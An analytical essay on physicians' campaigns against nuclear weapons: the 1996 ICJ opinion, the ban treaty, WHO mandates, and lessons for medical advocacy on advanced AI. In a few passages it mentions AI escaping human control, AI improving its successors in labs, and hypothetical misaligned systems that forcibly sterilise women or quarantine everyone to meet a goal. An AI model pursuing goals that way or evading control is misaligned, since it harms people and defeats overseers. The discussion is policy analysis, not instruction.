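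The campaign might have anticipated this. Judge Oda, who voted with the majority, noted that the WHO's own legal counsel had repeatedly warned that the agency was not competent to ask. Judge Weeramantry dissented, arguing that prevention is part of every health authority's work and that a country hit by a nuclear attack would have to turn to the WHO because its own health services would have collapsed. He was making the medical-consequences argument in legal terms, but most of the judges did not accept that it gave a health agency a say on the law of war.

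### What the Court told the General Assembly

The Court agreed by 13 votes to 1 to answer the General Assembly, which can ask about any legal question. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) lists six findings:

| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| No rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | 14–0 |
| No rule prohibits it completely and everywhere | 11–3 |
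| Any threat or use must obey the UN Charter's rules on force and self-defence | 14–0 |
| Any threat or use must also obey the law of armed conflict | 14–0 |
| Threat or use would generally break that law, but the Court cannot say whether it would do so in extreme self-defence, with a state's survival at stake | 7–7, decided by the president's casting vote |
| States must negotiate in good faith, and complete, nuclear disarmament | 14–0 |

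The fifth finding is the main one. The judges started from the UN Charter. It allows proportionate self-defence and does not mention particular weapons, so it doesn't rule out a nuclear response in every case. But a state defending itself must also follow humanitarian law. It must never attack civilians, use weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets, or cause soldiers unnecessary suffering. The Court thought nuclear weapons could hardly meet these requirements. However, it found no customary ban, because customary law depends partly on what states believe the law to be, and they were deeply divided. Many still relied on deterrence, threatening to use the weapons to prevent an attack.

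The tie makes the judges look more evenly split than they were. Three of the seven who voted against the fifth finding had also voted against the second, which suggests they wanted a complete ban. If so, ten of the fourteen thought using nuclear weapons would be illegal at least in general.

Evidence about injuries mattered to the first half of the main finding. The Court said it had to take account of the weapons' capacity to cause "untold human suffering" and to harm future generations. The evidence could not resolve the second half, because a judge cannot infer from how badly people would suffer whether a state may inflict that suffering to save itself.

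The opinion has had little visible effect on the nuclear powers. According to IPPNW's history of the project, the strongest evidence of a change in policy is in Russia's military doctrine, which allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the state's existence was in danger. The wording does resemble the Court's, but if Russia borrowed it, it borrowed the exception in the Court's opinion. The European Leadership Network's *Thirty years later, the ICJ's advisory opinion on nuclear weapons still matters* (2026) emphasises that the Court tied the legality of a nuclear threat to the legality of carrying it out. It also cites recent threats by Vladimir Putin over Ukraine and remarks by Donald Trump over Iran, so the opinion has evidently not stopped leaders from making nuclear threats.

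### A ban without the nuclear powers

IPPNW launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in Vienna in 2007, though Lee and colleagues date its beginnings to 2006. The campaign focused on what nuclear weapons do to people rather than how they affect the balance of power. IPPNW estimated that even a limited regional nuclear war could put more than two billion people at risk of starvation, many of them far from the fighting. That risk gave countries without nuclear weapons an obvious interest in the debate, even though they had little standing to argue about deterrence.

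Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on these humanitarian effects in 2013 and 2014. Delegates again cited the Court's unanimous finding that states must negotiate disarmament, and began to speak of a "legal gap", because no treaty banned nuclear weapons outright. In 2016 the World Medical Association, the International Council of Nurses and the World Federation of Public Health Associations joined IPPNW in presenting a UN working group with the health case for a ban. These federations could claim to speak for far more health workers than a campaigning group could.

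The working group failed to reach consensus that August and instead voted to recommend negotiations. The General Assembly then called a conference open to every state, which no state could block. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use them. ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize, and the treaty came into force in 2021.

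The treaty became possible when countries without nuclear weapons decided to stop waiting for those that had them. IPPNW's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2026) recalls that campaigners had debated whether to keep "banging on the doors" of the nuclear powers. Medical and scientific evidence gave the other countries a reason to act, and a forum without vetoes let them do so. Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist and co-president of IPPNW, told the treaty's first review conference on 3 December 2026 that this evidence "is the reason this Treaty exists" (IPPNW, 2026). That is too strong, because much of the evidence had been available since the 1980s.

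The treaty now has 75 members, and another 26 states have signed but not yet joined, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists the other absentees as NATO's members, South Korea, Australia and Japan, which rely on American nuclear weapons for protection.

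A nuclear-armed state that joined the treaty would have to give up its weapons, whatever its rivals did. Governments that believe in deterrence think this would make an attack more likely, while the treaty's members think it would make one less likely. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported that the members' declaration on 4 December rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts". More medical evidence is unlikely to settle this disagreement, because deterrence depends on everyone knowing how terrible a nuclear war would be.

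### Can a treaty influence states that refuse it?

The treaty binds only its members, but it could still influence other countries. By stigmatizing the weapons, a ban might make allies less willing to host them, banks less willing to finance them or voters less willing to pay for them. It might also help create a customary rule. In 1996 the Court thought that earlier treaties restricting nuclear weapons might foreshadow a general prohibition. But it also found that continued reliance on deterrence was hindering a customary ban, and that reliance continues.

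Events since 2017 have mostly moved away from disarmament. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving no binding limits on American and Russian strategic arsenals for the first time since 1972. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, and UN officials expect the number to grow. Even IPPNW concedes in its history of the treaty that elimination "seems farther away than ever".

Supporters can reply that the nuclear powers might have behaved even worse without the treaty, and that law works slowly. Egypt's representative told the Court in 1995 that its first opinion on South West Africa, now Namibia, had taken 40 years to have an effect. Supporters may be right, but effects that slow are hard to test for after nine years. So far there is no good evidence that the treaty has reduced any country's arsenal. It has achieved more among its own members, which agreed in December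 to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

### The WHO returns to the subject

In August 2023, more than a hundred medical journals took up the cause again by publishing the same editorial. It asked health professionals to press the nuclear-armed states to adopt a no-first-use policy and take their weapons off high alert. A second joint editorial, *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us*, followed in 2025. It praised the WHO's reports of the 1980s as "landmark" work and called it "shameful" that France, Britain and Russia had opposed a new UN study of nuclear war. Joint editorials reach doctors who don't read disarmament magazines, but they commit only the journals' editors, not the profession.

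The WHO's mandate on nuclear war lapsed in 2020 at the routine end of its term, according to IPPNW's *We need to end nuclear weapons before they end us* (2025). IPPNW campaigned to restore it. Twelve countries, including Kazakhstan and the Marshall Islands, where the Soviet Union and the United States respectively had tested nuclear bombs, proposed a draft resolution, *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (WHO, 2025). It asked the agency to update its old reports and to report on progress in 2029.

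The World Health Assembly passed the resolution on 26 May 2025. *The WHO Resolution on the Effects of Nuclear War on Public Health* reports 86 votes to 14, with 28 abstentions. Fletcher (2025), in *WHO Mandated to Update of 30-Year-Old Review on Health Impacts*, reports 84 votes in favour. Russia, North Korea, Britain and France voted against, and China, India, Israel and Pakistan abstained. The British delegate, speaking for about 16 European countries, said that everyone already knew a nuclear war would be devastating, that no update could materially change this, and that the work would duplicate other UN studies when money was short. The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, answered that "a constant reminder would also be important".

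The British objection has some merit, because the main conclusion has not changed since the Boston articles of 1962, but the details have. The 1987 revision showed how much scientists had learned about the climate in only four years, and the WHO has not revised the reports since 1993.

In December 2024, the General Assembly created the panel that is conducting the study Britain did not want duplicated. Its 21 experts, including specialists in public health and medicine, are due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war from the first days to decades afterwards, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The United Nations last carried out a comparable study in 1988. The panel must also take evidence from outside groups, and it held a consultation in New York in April 2026, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II*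 (2026).

### A WHO mandate on AI

The Court's 1996 refusal is a useful guide to what the WHO could do about AI. The judges said the WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons "or of any other hazardous activity", and may take measures to prevent those effects. The Assembly could therefore ask the WHO to estimate how health services would cope with an engineered pandemic, or with a cyberattack that disabled hospitals for weeks. The Assembly should not ask whether building a dangerous model is legal, or how fast companies should be allowed to develop AI.

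The 2025 vote shows that such a resolution can pass without the support of the most powerful countries. Those countries would probably object again that the work duplicates other studies, so the WHO would need an answer. It could sensibly leave forecasts of AI's abilities to other bodies and study only the consequences for health. That would also help with timing, because the first WHO report took about two years from mandate to publication. That is far too slow for a survey of AI models but reasonable for a study of hospital capacity and vaccine supplies.

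Loss of control would be harder to fit into such a mandate, because the WHO would need someone else to supply a realistic scenario.

### The UN's panel on AI

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They serve in a personal capacity and will report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and wider effects. IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* gives their term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029 and lists two nominees from the United States and one from Russia.

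Doctors would find it much easier to submit evidence to this panel than to win a new WHO mandate. They could send it a version of the Boston calculation for an engineered outbreak, stating the assumptions so that the panel could change them as AI models improve. The panel reports annually, so it could correct an estimate within a year or so. If it held a consultation like the nuclear panel's, medical associations could submit their evidence then. They could also suggest which health experts the panel should hear.

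Such evidence would be harder to dismiss if, like the WHO's reports of the 1980s, it described consequences and left policy to others.

### Asking the Court about AI

The General Assembly could also ask the Court about AI. A promising question might be whether a government must stop companies on its territory from creating a serious risk of catastrophe in other countries. The WHO could not ask this, for the same reason it could not ask about nuclear weapons, so doctors would again need lawyers and friendly governments.

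Climate change offers a more encouraging precedent than nuclear weapons. The General Assembly voted unanimously to ask for an opinion on states' climate obligations, 98 states took part, and the Court answered unanimously in July 2025. Burri (2025), in *The ICJ's Opinion on Climate Change*, notes that the judges applied customary law to greenhouse gas emissions, so states may have duties beyond the treaties they have signed. In May 2026 the General Assembly passed a resolution to put the opinion into practice. Kouchakji, in *Climate crisis*, expects the resolution to help people bringing future climate cases.

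The judges in the climate case could draw on decades of research and a broad scientific consensus, but on loss of control of AI they would hear serious experts contradict one another. In 1996 the Court did not decide whether using nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence would be lawful, partly because of the limited "elements of fact at its disposal", and it could well say the same about AI. Misuse would be a better subject, because the link between a pathogen and the harm it causes is much less disputed.

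An unfavorable answer from the Court could also do damage. If it found that no existing rule limits the development of dangerous AI, developers and their governments would quote that answer for years. The World Court Project had a similar worry about nuclear weapons before it began. Australia told the judges that nuclear weapons were illegal, but still asked them not to answer in case they decided otherwise. Campaigners would do better to wait to ask the Court until the UN's panel has published findings that most governments accept.

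### A treaty without the leading AI states

A treaty is the most ambitious of these steps. The laureates who met near Rome in July 2026 have already called for a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear command. Other countries could draft a broader one on catastrophic AI risk without waiting for the United States and China, just as countries without nuclear weapons drafted the 2017 treaty banning those weapons without waiting for the nuclear powers.

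Such a treaty would apparently achieve very little, because only about one in nine notable AI models of 2024 came from outside those two countries.

However, members of an AI treaty would have leverage that the nuclear ban's members lack, because frontier developers want customers everywhere, while nuclear powers have no need to sell warheads abroad. Members could refuse to let a company sell a model in their countries until independent testers had checked, for example, that it would not help a novice make a pathogen. Microbiologists could help design the tests. If enough large markets joined, a developer might find it cheaper to meet the standard everywhere than to build a separate version for each country.

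The members would lose access to useful AI whenever a company decided that their market was not worth the trouble. They would also have no leverage over models that a company kept for its own use. A company doesn't need foreign customers to have an AI system improve its successors inside a laboratory, and that is one of the settings in which people worry most about losing control.

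## Where did the professional campaigns fail, and what does speaking out cost in trust?

In 1986, the year after IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize, the world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,300 warheads. By the start of 2026 they had fallen by more than 80%, to about 12,187, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count. Most of that decline is hard to credit to the campaigners, because it happened in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended, when doctors could hardly get anyone to listen to them.

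### After the Cold War

Ira Helfand, an American doctor who helped revive Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) in the late 1970s, thinks the movement's biggest failure was letting the public forget about nuclear weapons. When the Berlin Wall came down in 1989, even Helfand threw out many of his files, keeping a few to show his children why he had so often been away. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Ira Helfand* (2023), he recalls co-writing a 2012 article on the famine a nuclear war could cause. *The New York Times* turned it down and, on the same day, ran a piece on how well polar bears swim. An editor told him the paper would consider such an article if the danger of nuclear war ever grew.

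Physicists drifted away too. Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021) write that many activist scientists set the issue aside as public concern waned.

Helfand also thinks nuclear weapons would have been easier to abolish in the 1990s, when the United States, Russia and China were getting along. If so, the campaigners lost their large following when agreement became easier. Something similar had happened after the test ban of 1963. Doctors drew people in by frightening them, and better relations with Moscow removed the fear but left thousands of weapons in place. A campaign on AI could lose its following in the same way, for instance after a first law that deals with only part of the danger.

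The number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The overall total still falls only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). China, with about 620 warheads, is expanding fastest. In March 2026 President Macron announced that he had ordered more warheads for France and that the country would stop publishing the size of its arsenal.

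New START still has no successor. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November but reached only modest agreements, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, which has little reason to accept limits while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads. Doctors didn't cause this reversal, but it suggests that whatever they taught governments in the 1980s did not last.

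IPPNW has shrunk as well, but it is hard to say by how much because the published figures cover different groups. The Nobel Prize website's history, *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War*, gives more than 145,000 doctors and other health professionals in the mid-1980s. Maddocks (2014), an Australian professor of palliative care active in the movement, says it claimed over 200,000 members by 1985. IPPNW itself puts the number at about 200,000 as the Cold War ended, including "concerned citizens". The *Our members* page of IANSA, a network against gun violence that IPPNW belongs to, now says "tens of thousands", again including citizens.

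Donors also left. Helfand says IPPNW gets almost no money from foundations, and PSR went years without any for its nuclear work. Recruiting is difficult too. Doctors who hear him speak often say they want to help, but he suspects that most then hear nothing more about nuclear war for weeks and decide he must have been wrong. AI campaigners don't have that problem at the moment, since AI is in the news every day.

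### Most doctors stayed out

Even at their height, the campaigns involved only a small minority of doctors. Maddocks says PSR grew to more than 20,000 members in the early 1980s. The United States then had roughly half a million doctors, so at most about one in 25 belonged. Britain's Medical Association for the Prevention of War, founded in 1951, rarely had more than 400 members.

Maddocks blames a tradition that took medical ethics to mean behaving properly towards individual patients and saw public health as dull and vaguely left-wing. When he invited an experienced family doctor to talk to medical students, the doctor told them that ethics amounted to leaving women alone and not disparaging colleagues.

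Lee and colleagues add some practical reasons. Campaigning takes time away from patients and research, is unpaid, and can damage relations with colleagues or hold back a career. They suggest that shaming doctors who ignore the threat may be worthwhile, given how many lives are at stake. A campaigning group might be able to do that without harming itself, but a professional association that shamed its own members would soon lose some of them.

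Doctors find it easier to defend political campaigns about injuries they treat. When the National Rifle Association told American doctors to "stay in their lane" on gun violence in 2018, those who treated gunshot wounds answered, "This is our lane." Few living doctors have treated anyone injured by a nuclear bomb, and none has treated victims of an AI catastrophe.

With nuclear war out of the news, the campaigning groups took on other causes. The two British groups merged in 1992 as Medact, whose founding statement covered population growth, underdevelopment, the environment and the redistribution of the world's resources. The Australian group renamed itself the Medical Association for Global Survival "in a rush of conference enthusiasm", then reconsidered. PSR added fossil fuels, climate change and excessive military spending to its list of the gravest threats to health (Lin, 2025, *Health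 Professionals Speak Out against the New Nuclear Arms Race*).

The wider agenda had some advantages, since PSR's climate work at least attracted money. But it narrowed the range of doctors who could comfortably join. A doctor who feared nuclear war but also wanted a larger army would have felt out of place.

### The letter against Sakharov

Maddocks explains that IPPNW limited itself to nuclear war, which ruled out any discussion of human rights, conventional weapons, nuclear power or the problems of any one country. American members therefore couldn't use the group to protest against the treatment of Soviet dissidents, and critics concluded that it was a communist front.

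Chazov was the easiest target. He had signed the 1973 letter attacking Andrei Sakharov, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975 and was in internal exile when IPPNW won it in 1985. The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, tried to talk the Nobel committee out of the award, and his party's general secretary said NATO deserved it more. One headline read "KGB wins Nobel Peace Prize", according to Peace Magazine's *The Friendship of Two Heart Doctors*. The conservative American magazine Chronicles wrote that Chazov's masters in the Kremlin had authorised the attack on Sakharov, if not written it themselves.

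Time reported that journalists at a press conference in Oslo were haranguing Chazov about the letter when a Soviet television reporter collapsed in cardiac arrest. Lown, Chazov and other doctors in the room resuscitated him in front of the cameras. Lown then told the press that Soviet and American doctors cooperate when a crisis comes, which didn't answer the question about the letter.

IPPNW had better answers for its one-issue rule. Without the rule, Soviet doctors could hardly have taken part, and the group would have had no broadcast to Soviet viewers and no meetings with Gorbachev. Lown also argued, when he accepted the prize, that survival is the right on which all others depend. The practical defence seems stronger, at least to anyone who thinks those contacts did some good, because the appeal to survival would excuse silence about almost anything.

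The group did not always give way to its Soviet members. It protested against every reported nuclear test, whichever country carried it out. Before its 1986 congress in Cologne, the German organisers rejected a Soviet psychiatrist whom Russian émigrés associated with locking up dissidents in mental hospitals. The Soviet members said they knew nothing of this but agreed to find someone else. The ban on discussing nuclear power broke down at the same congress, a few weeks after the Chernobyl disaster.

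American and Chinese doctors who formed a group on AI would have to make a similar bargain. They would probably have to exclude state surveillance and censorship from the group's agenda, and the American members would have to explain why. Publishing the list of excluded subjects at the start would help, as would checking, before a journalist does, what prospective partners have signed.

### From diagnosis to prescription

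An IPPNW poster showed a hand writing "Cease Nuclear Testing" on a prescription pad. The group's claim that hospitals could not cope with a nuclear war was a medical judgment, but ending tests was a foreign policy, and whether it would work depended on how governments reacted. When the Soviet Union stopped testing, the United States continued.

Some doctors have gone further and forecast war. Helfand said in 2023 that unless countries abolish nuclear weapons, a nuclear war will probably come within five or ten years. He acknowledged that people had made the same prediction in 1980 and "probably were right, even though they were wrong". He meant that the world had been lucky, which may be true. But doctors have no special method for estimating the chance of war, and the public can't check a forecast if its supporters still call it right after it fails.

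Defenders of the campaigns can reply that doctors have always pressed for policies outside the clinic, and that they called for seat belts without being car engineers. The comparison supports the campaigns only partly, because researchers could compare road deaths before and after a seat-belt law, but nobody can count the nuclear wars that a treaty prevented.

IPPNW's later division of labour is a more convincing answer. Helfand says that in ICAN, the campaign for the nuclear ban treaty, people who understood the UN worked to secure the treaty while doctors explained what the weapons would do.

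In the early 1980s, American doctors who favoured civil defence formed a rival group, Doctors for Disaster Preparedness. Jane Orient, an internist in Arizona, became its best-known spokeswoman. The group argued that many people outside the areas of blast and fire could survive fallout with simple shelters and some training, and that doctors who called all preparation futile could cause avoidable deaths.

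The rival group was partly right on the narrow medical point. Shelter reduces a person's dose of radiation, and a real attack might be smaller than the ones in PSR's scenarios. PSR's members could answer that survivors would leave their shelters to find no hospitals and little food. The rival group was no less political than its opponents. It supported missile defence and later invited speakers who dispute mainstream climate science. Its existence was still evidence that medical training doesn't commit anyone to disarmament. A medical campaign to slow down AI should expect a rival group too, probably one that emphasises the patients whom AI-designed drugs could save.

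### The Red Cross and unnecessary suffering

The International Committee of the Red Cross made a more careful attempt to turn medical evidence into a rule. The law of war prohibits weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering" but doesn't define how much suffering is too much. In 1997 the Committee published the SIrUS Project, named after the initials of that phrase, in which the surgeon Robin Coupland and other experts proposed a measurable limit.

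They began with what ordinary weapons do, using records of more than 26,000 wounded people from the Committee's hospitals. They then listed effects that bullets and shell fragments do not commonly have. A weapon would be suspect if its design led to any of these:

- a specific disease, an abnormal physical or psychological state, or a specific permanent disability or disfigurement;
- deaths among more than 25% of casualties in the field, or more than 5% of those who reach hospital;
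- wounds in the largest of the three grades that Red Cross surgeons use;
- injuries for which no well-recognised and proven treatment exists.

The World Medical Association supported the project, but several governments, including the United States, did not. Their main objection was that, legally, suffering is "unnecessary" only in comparison with a weapon's military advantage, which hospital records don't show. A weapon that kills 30% of the people it hits might still be lawful if no less harmful one could stop a tank. Critics also objected that the records covered only people who had lived long enough to reach a Red Cross hospital, many of them civilians, and that the surgeons often didn't know exactly what had caused the wounds.

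Coupland's team had anticipated the legal objection. Under the proposal, a government whose weapon had one of the four effects would still weigh the weapon's military usefulness and ask whether another weapon could do the same job. The limits would only have required the government to justify the weapon, but many states didn't want doctors to decide which weapons needed a justification. The Committee withdrew the criteria in 2001 and concentrated on getting governments to review the legality of their own new weapons.

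Biologists could have the same problem if they proposed a limit on AI models, for example that no company may release a model that doubles a novice's chance of growing a dangerous virus. They can measure the increase, at least on harmless substitute tasks. But whether doubling is too much also depends on the model's other uses, and developers would say the substitute tasks are unrealistic. The biologists' position would be easier to defend if they published the measurement and asked governments to set the limit.

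### How much people trust doctors

American doctors have less public trust to draw on than they had in 2020. In Gallup's regular polls on the honesty and ethics of different occupations, 77% of Americans rated doctors high or very high in December 2020, and 53% did four years later. Part of the drop was a return to normal, since the 2020 figure was a pandemic peak, up from 65% the year before. Nurses still ranked first in 2024, at 76%, and fewer than a quarter of respondents gave lawyers a high rating.

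In a 2024 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, Roy Perlis and colleagues reported a steeper fall in trust. In their surveys of about 443,000 adults across all fifty states, some of whom responded more than once, the share with "a lot" of trust in doctors and hospitals dropped from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. The respondents came from online panels rather than a random sample. The question also combined doctors with hospitals, so anger about hospital bills may have lowered the result.

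These polls measure general reputation. Someone who trusts a doctor to treat pneumonia may not care what the doctor thinks about neural networks. But the results suggest that a warning about hospital capacity should come from nurses as well as doctors.

### When experts take sides

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following year Floyd Zhang ran an experiment with more than 4,000 Americans to test how the endorsement had affected trust in the journal. Zhang randomly assigned participants to read about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2023.

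Trump supporters who read about the endorsement said they trusted *Nature* much less than the comparison group did. They were also less likely to request its articles on Covid-19 vaccines when Zhang offered them, and they trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters' trust barely rose. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate, so the journal gained almost nothing while losing trust among readers who might have needed its advice.

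In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues published a test of advocacy milder than a journal's endorsement of a candidate. In it, 1,235 Americans read a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist, who only reported a finding in some versions and also called for action in others. Only one of the six versions hurt his credibility, the one in which he called for more nuclear power stations. Calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations, also a specific policy, did not hurt it. Whether people object apparently depends on what the scientist recommends.

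Health seems to be a good way to talk about climate change. Teresa Myers and colleagues had 1,127 Americans read about climate change as a danger to the environment, health or national security, and reported in 2012 that the health version was the most likely to make readers hopeful. The security version seemed to anger some people who doubted climate change. But the experiment varied only the subject of the article, so it didn't measure whether the speaker makes a difference. Surveys have also found that Americans trust their own doctor more than most other sources on how climate change affects health, but they don't show whose advice people would follow.

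Before Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020, Emily Breza and colleagues ran a trial of Facebook advertisements in which doctors and nurses asked people to stay at home. In the randomly chosen counties that got the most advertising, the distance people travelled before the holidays fell by about one percentage point more than elsewhere. Covid-19 infections afterwards fell by 3.5% in the areas that had more advertising. These effects are small but worthwhile for a cheap campaign. The trial didn't test other speakers, so the effects may be mostly due to the message itself.

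None of these experiments was about AI. Unlike a request not to travel during a pandemic, a doctor's call for limits on AI models is mostly not medical advice. Researchers could fairly easily run a direct test by showing people the same warning under the name of a doctor, an AI researcher, a company executive or no one. One version could be about an engineered pandemic and another about loss of control of AI. Doctors would plausibly do better with the first version. Researchers should also measure whether people trust doctors less on vaccines afterwards, because a loss of trust there could lead to deaths.

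### The argument over an AI safety movement

People who want stricter controls on AI disagree about whether to recruit the public. They have mostly worked as insiders, taking jobs in AI companies, governments and think tanks. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article from the AI policy news site Transformer, credits this approach with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, and Britain's AI Security Institute.

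Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that a popular campaign would do more harm than good. Large movements need a fixed demand, but useful AI policies keep changing with the technology. A movement formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would now be asking for something unworkable. Supporters also couldn't tell whether they were winning, because nobody can observe the risk of extinction going down. Leicht therefore expects them to drift towards causes that are easier to understand, such as jobs or dislike of technology companies.

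Leicht also worries about losing the support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks they did so because public opposition to the ban looked genuine. If donors had organised that opposition, the industry could have dismissed it as fake. And if a protester did something outrageous, opponents would blame every expert who worried about the same risk.

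Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, makes the opposite case. It argues that AI companies have far more money than their critics, so the critics need many supporters. A San Francisco protest that March, with rather technical slogans about pausing AI, drew at most a couple of hundred people. A poll by the research group Seismic had found that existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, wants campaigners to join forces with people worried about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. Otherwise, McCoy argues, Congress will write its AI laws without them.

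On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack, but its link to the suspect was the kind of association Leicht had warned about. Supporters of a movement reply that angry people are more dangerous when they have no peaceful way to act.

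Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, says that radicals can help or hurt moderates. Her group found that Insulate Britain, whose members blocked motorways, was unpopular but drew attention to home insulation. It also found that more moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht replies that this works only when the public can tell radicals from moderates, which is unlikely if the same donors pay for both.

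Leicht's point about changing demands is hard to answer. The climate movement, which some of the critics want to copy, can at least base its demands on measured temperatures. The worry about fake support is more speculative, because no one has tested how senators would have reacted to an organised campaign. McCoy's coalition might win laws that protect children and workers without reducing catastrophic risk.

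Leicht favours narrow organisations that credibly represent a particular group, such as Encode, which speaks for young people. A professional association fits that description well, but it would lose that credibility if it joined a broad campaign against AI companies or took money from AI safety donors without disclosing it.

A medical association will include doctors who fear AI, some who invest in it and some who want it to write their notes. They can agree on how many ventilators a region has without agreeing on whether to pause AI development. The British Medical Association took this approach in 1983, when it endorsed the casualty figures but declined to take a side on nuclear weapons. Members who want to say more can join a campaigning group and speak in its name.

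The association can also survey its members. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that 90% of the 9,650 Czech doctors they surveyed trusted the Covid-19 vaccines, while members of the public most commonly guessed 50%. The researchers told the true figure to a randomly chosen part of a sample of about 2,100 people, and vaccination in that group rose by around four percentage points and stayed higher for months. The figure was persuasive partly because doctors agreed so strongly about something they understood. A survey of doctors on engineered pandemics might find similar agreement, but one on loss of control probably would not, and the association would have to publish that result too.

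## What have doctors done about advanced AI, and what can health expertise add?

Doctors' first prominent warning about advanced AI came in May 2023, three weeks before the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement. *BMJ Global Health* published *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, by Frederik Federspiel, Ruth Mitchell of IPPNW and three colleagues. The article covered surveillance and manipulation, autonomous weapons and mass unemployment, and then AI that could escape human control. It compared this last danger to that of nuclear weapons in the 1980s, as Axios reported.

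The article called for a moratorium on "self-improving artificial general intelligence", according to *AI may pose ‘existential threat,’ physicians warn in BMJ* in Becker's Hospital Review. The term referred to a machine, then theoretical, that could learn and perform the full range of human tasks. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, which makes the demand less hypothetical but also harder to apply, because someone would have to decide how much of that work counts as self-improvement. The Rome declaration of 2026 was narrower, ruling out fully automated self-improvement only where people could not monitor and halt it.

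Richard Armitage, a British family doctor, used medical examples to illustrate the problem of misaligned goals in the May 2025 article that cites the anti-nuclear doctors as a precedent. Armitage suggested that an AI system told to reduce deaths in childbirth might sterilise women by force, and that one told to stop infections might quarantine everybody. Doctors, however, have no special way of knowing whether a real system would behave like that. That September, Armitage published a paper on artificial general intelligence as a threat to public health in the *Journal of Evaluation in Clinical Practice*, where Armitage is now an associate editor.

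By 2026 Armitage was arguing in *Global Public Health* that the near-term risks of AI are a public health problem. Doctors have much better evidence for this than for catastrophic risk, since they meet patients who have followed a chatbot's bad advice or become dependent on its company. But a doctor could accept this whole argument without worrying about a catastrophe.

### A medical specialty for human extinction

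The most ambitious medical proposal, *Why Should Extinction Medicine Be a Specialty?* (Kellis, 2025), argues for a new branch of medicine devoted to helping humanity survive. It starts from the case of a doctor whose patients are anxious about climate change, and mentions AI only alongside genetic engineering and nanotechnology in a list of discoveries that could lead to deadlier weapons. The article appeared in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, but publication there doesn't make it the Association's policy.

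Kellis makes the familiar argument that doctors must prevent what they cannot cure, and adds that medicine may be making things worse, since health care produces 4.4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Kellis also says that no profession has yet accepted a duty to prevent extinction. Anyone can set out to protect humanity without training, whereas a surgeon trains for nearly a decade. Kellis wants the new field to have a specialist society, a code of ethics, a fellowship and a journal. Most of its members would practise it as a second specialty, as many now practise disaster medicine.

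Kellis is right that people who work on extinction risks have no equivalent of a medical licence, but it is less clear that medicine should provide one. Kellis expects medical specialists in extinction risk to help judge which threats are credible, but assessing an asteroid threat takes an astronomer, and assessing an AI threat takes a computer scientist. Medical specialties also improve because doctors see how their patients fare, and an extinction specialist would never find out whether the advice had worked. A fellowship that taught doctors about engineered pandemics would be easier to set up and much closer to what they know.

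### AI in nuclear command

IPPNW's work on AI is mostly about keeping it away from nuclear weapons. In January 2025 it held a webinar with ICAN and Pugwash where Geoffrey Hinton spoke alongside Terumi Tanaka of Nihon Hidankyo, the organisation of Japanese atomic bomb survivors. At its Nagasaki congress that October, it set up a working group on AI and the nuclear threat. IPPNW's *Nuclear Weapons and AI* asks all nine nuclear-armed states not to integrate AI into the command and control of their weapons.

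International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) bases its concerns about AI on past false alarms. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were approaching, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the system was wrong. IPPNW fears that an AI system would have followed the protocol. It also fears that faster warfare would give leaders even less time to think.

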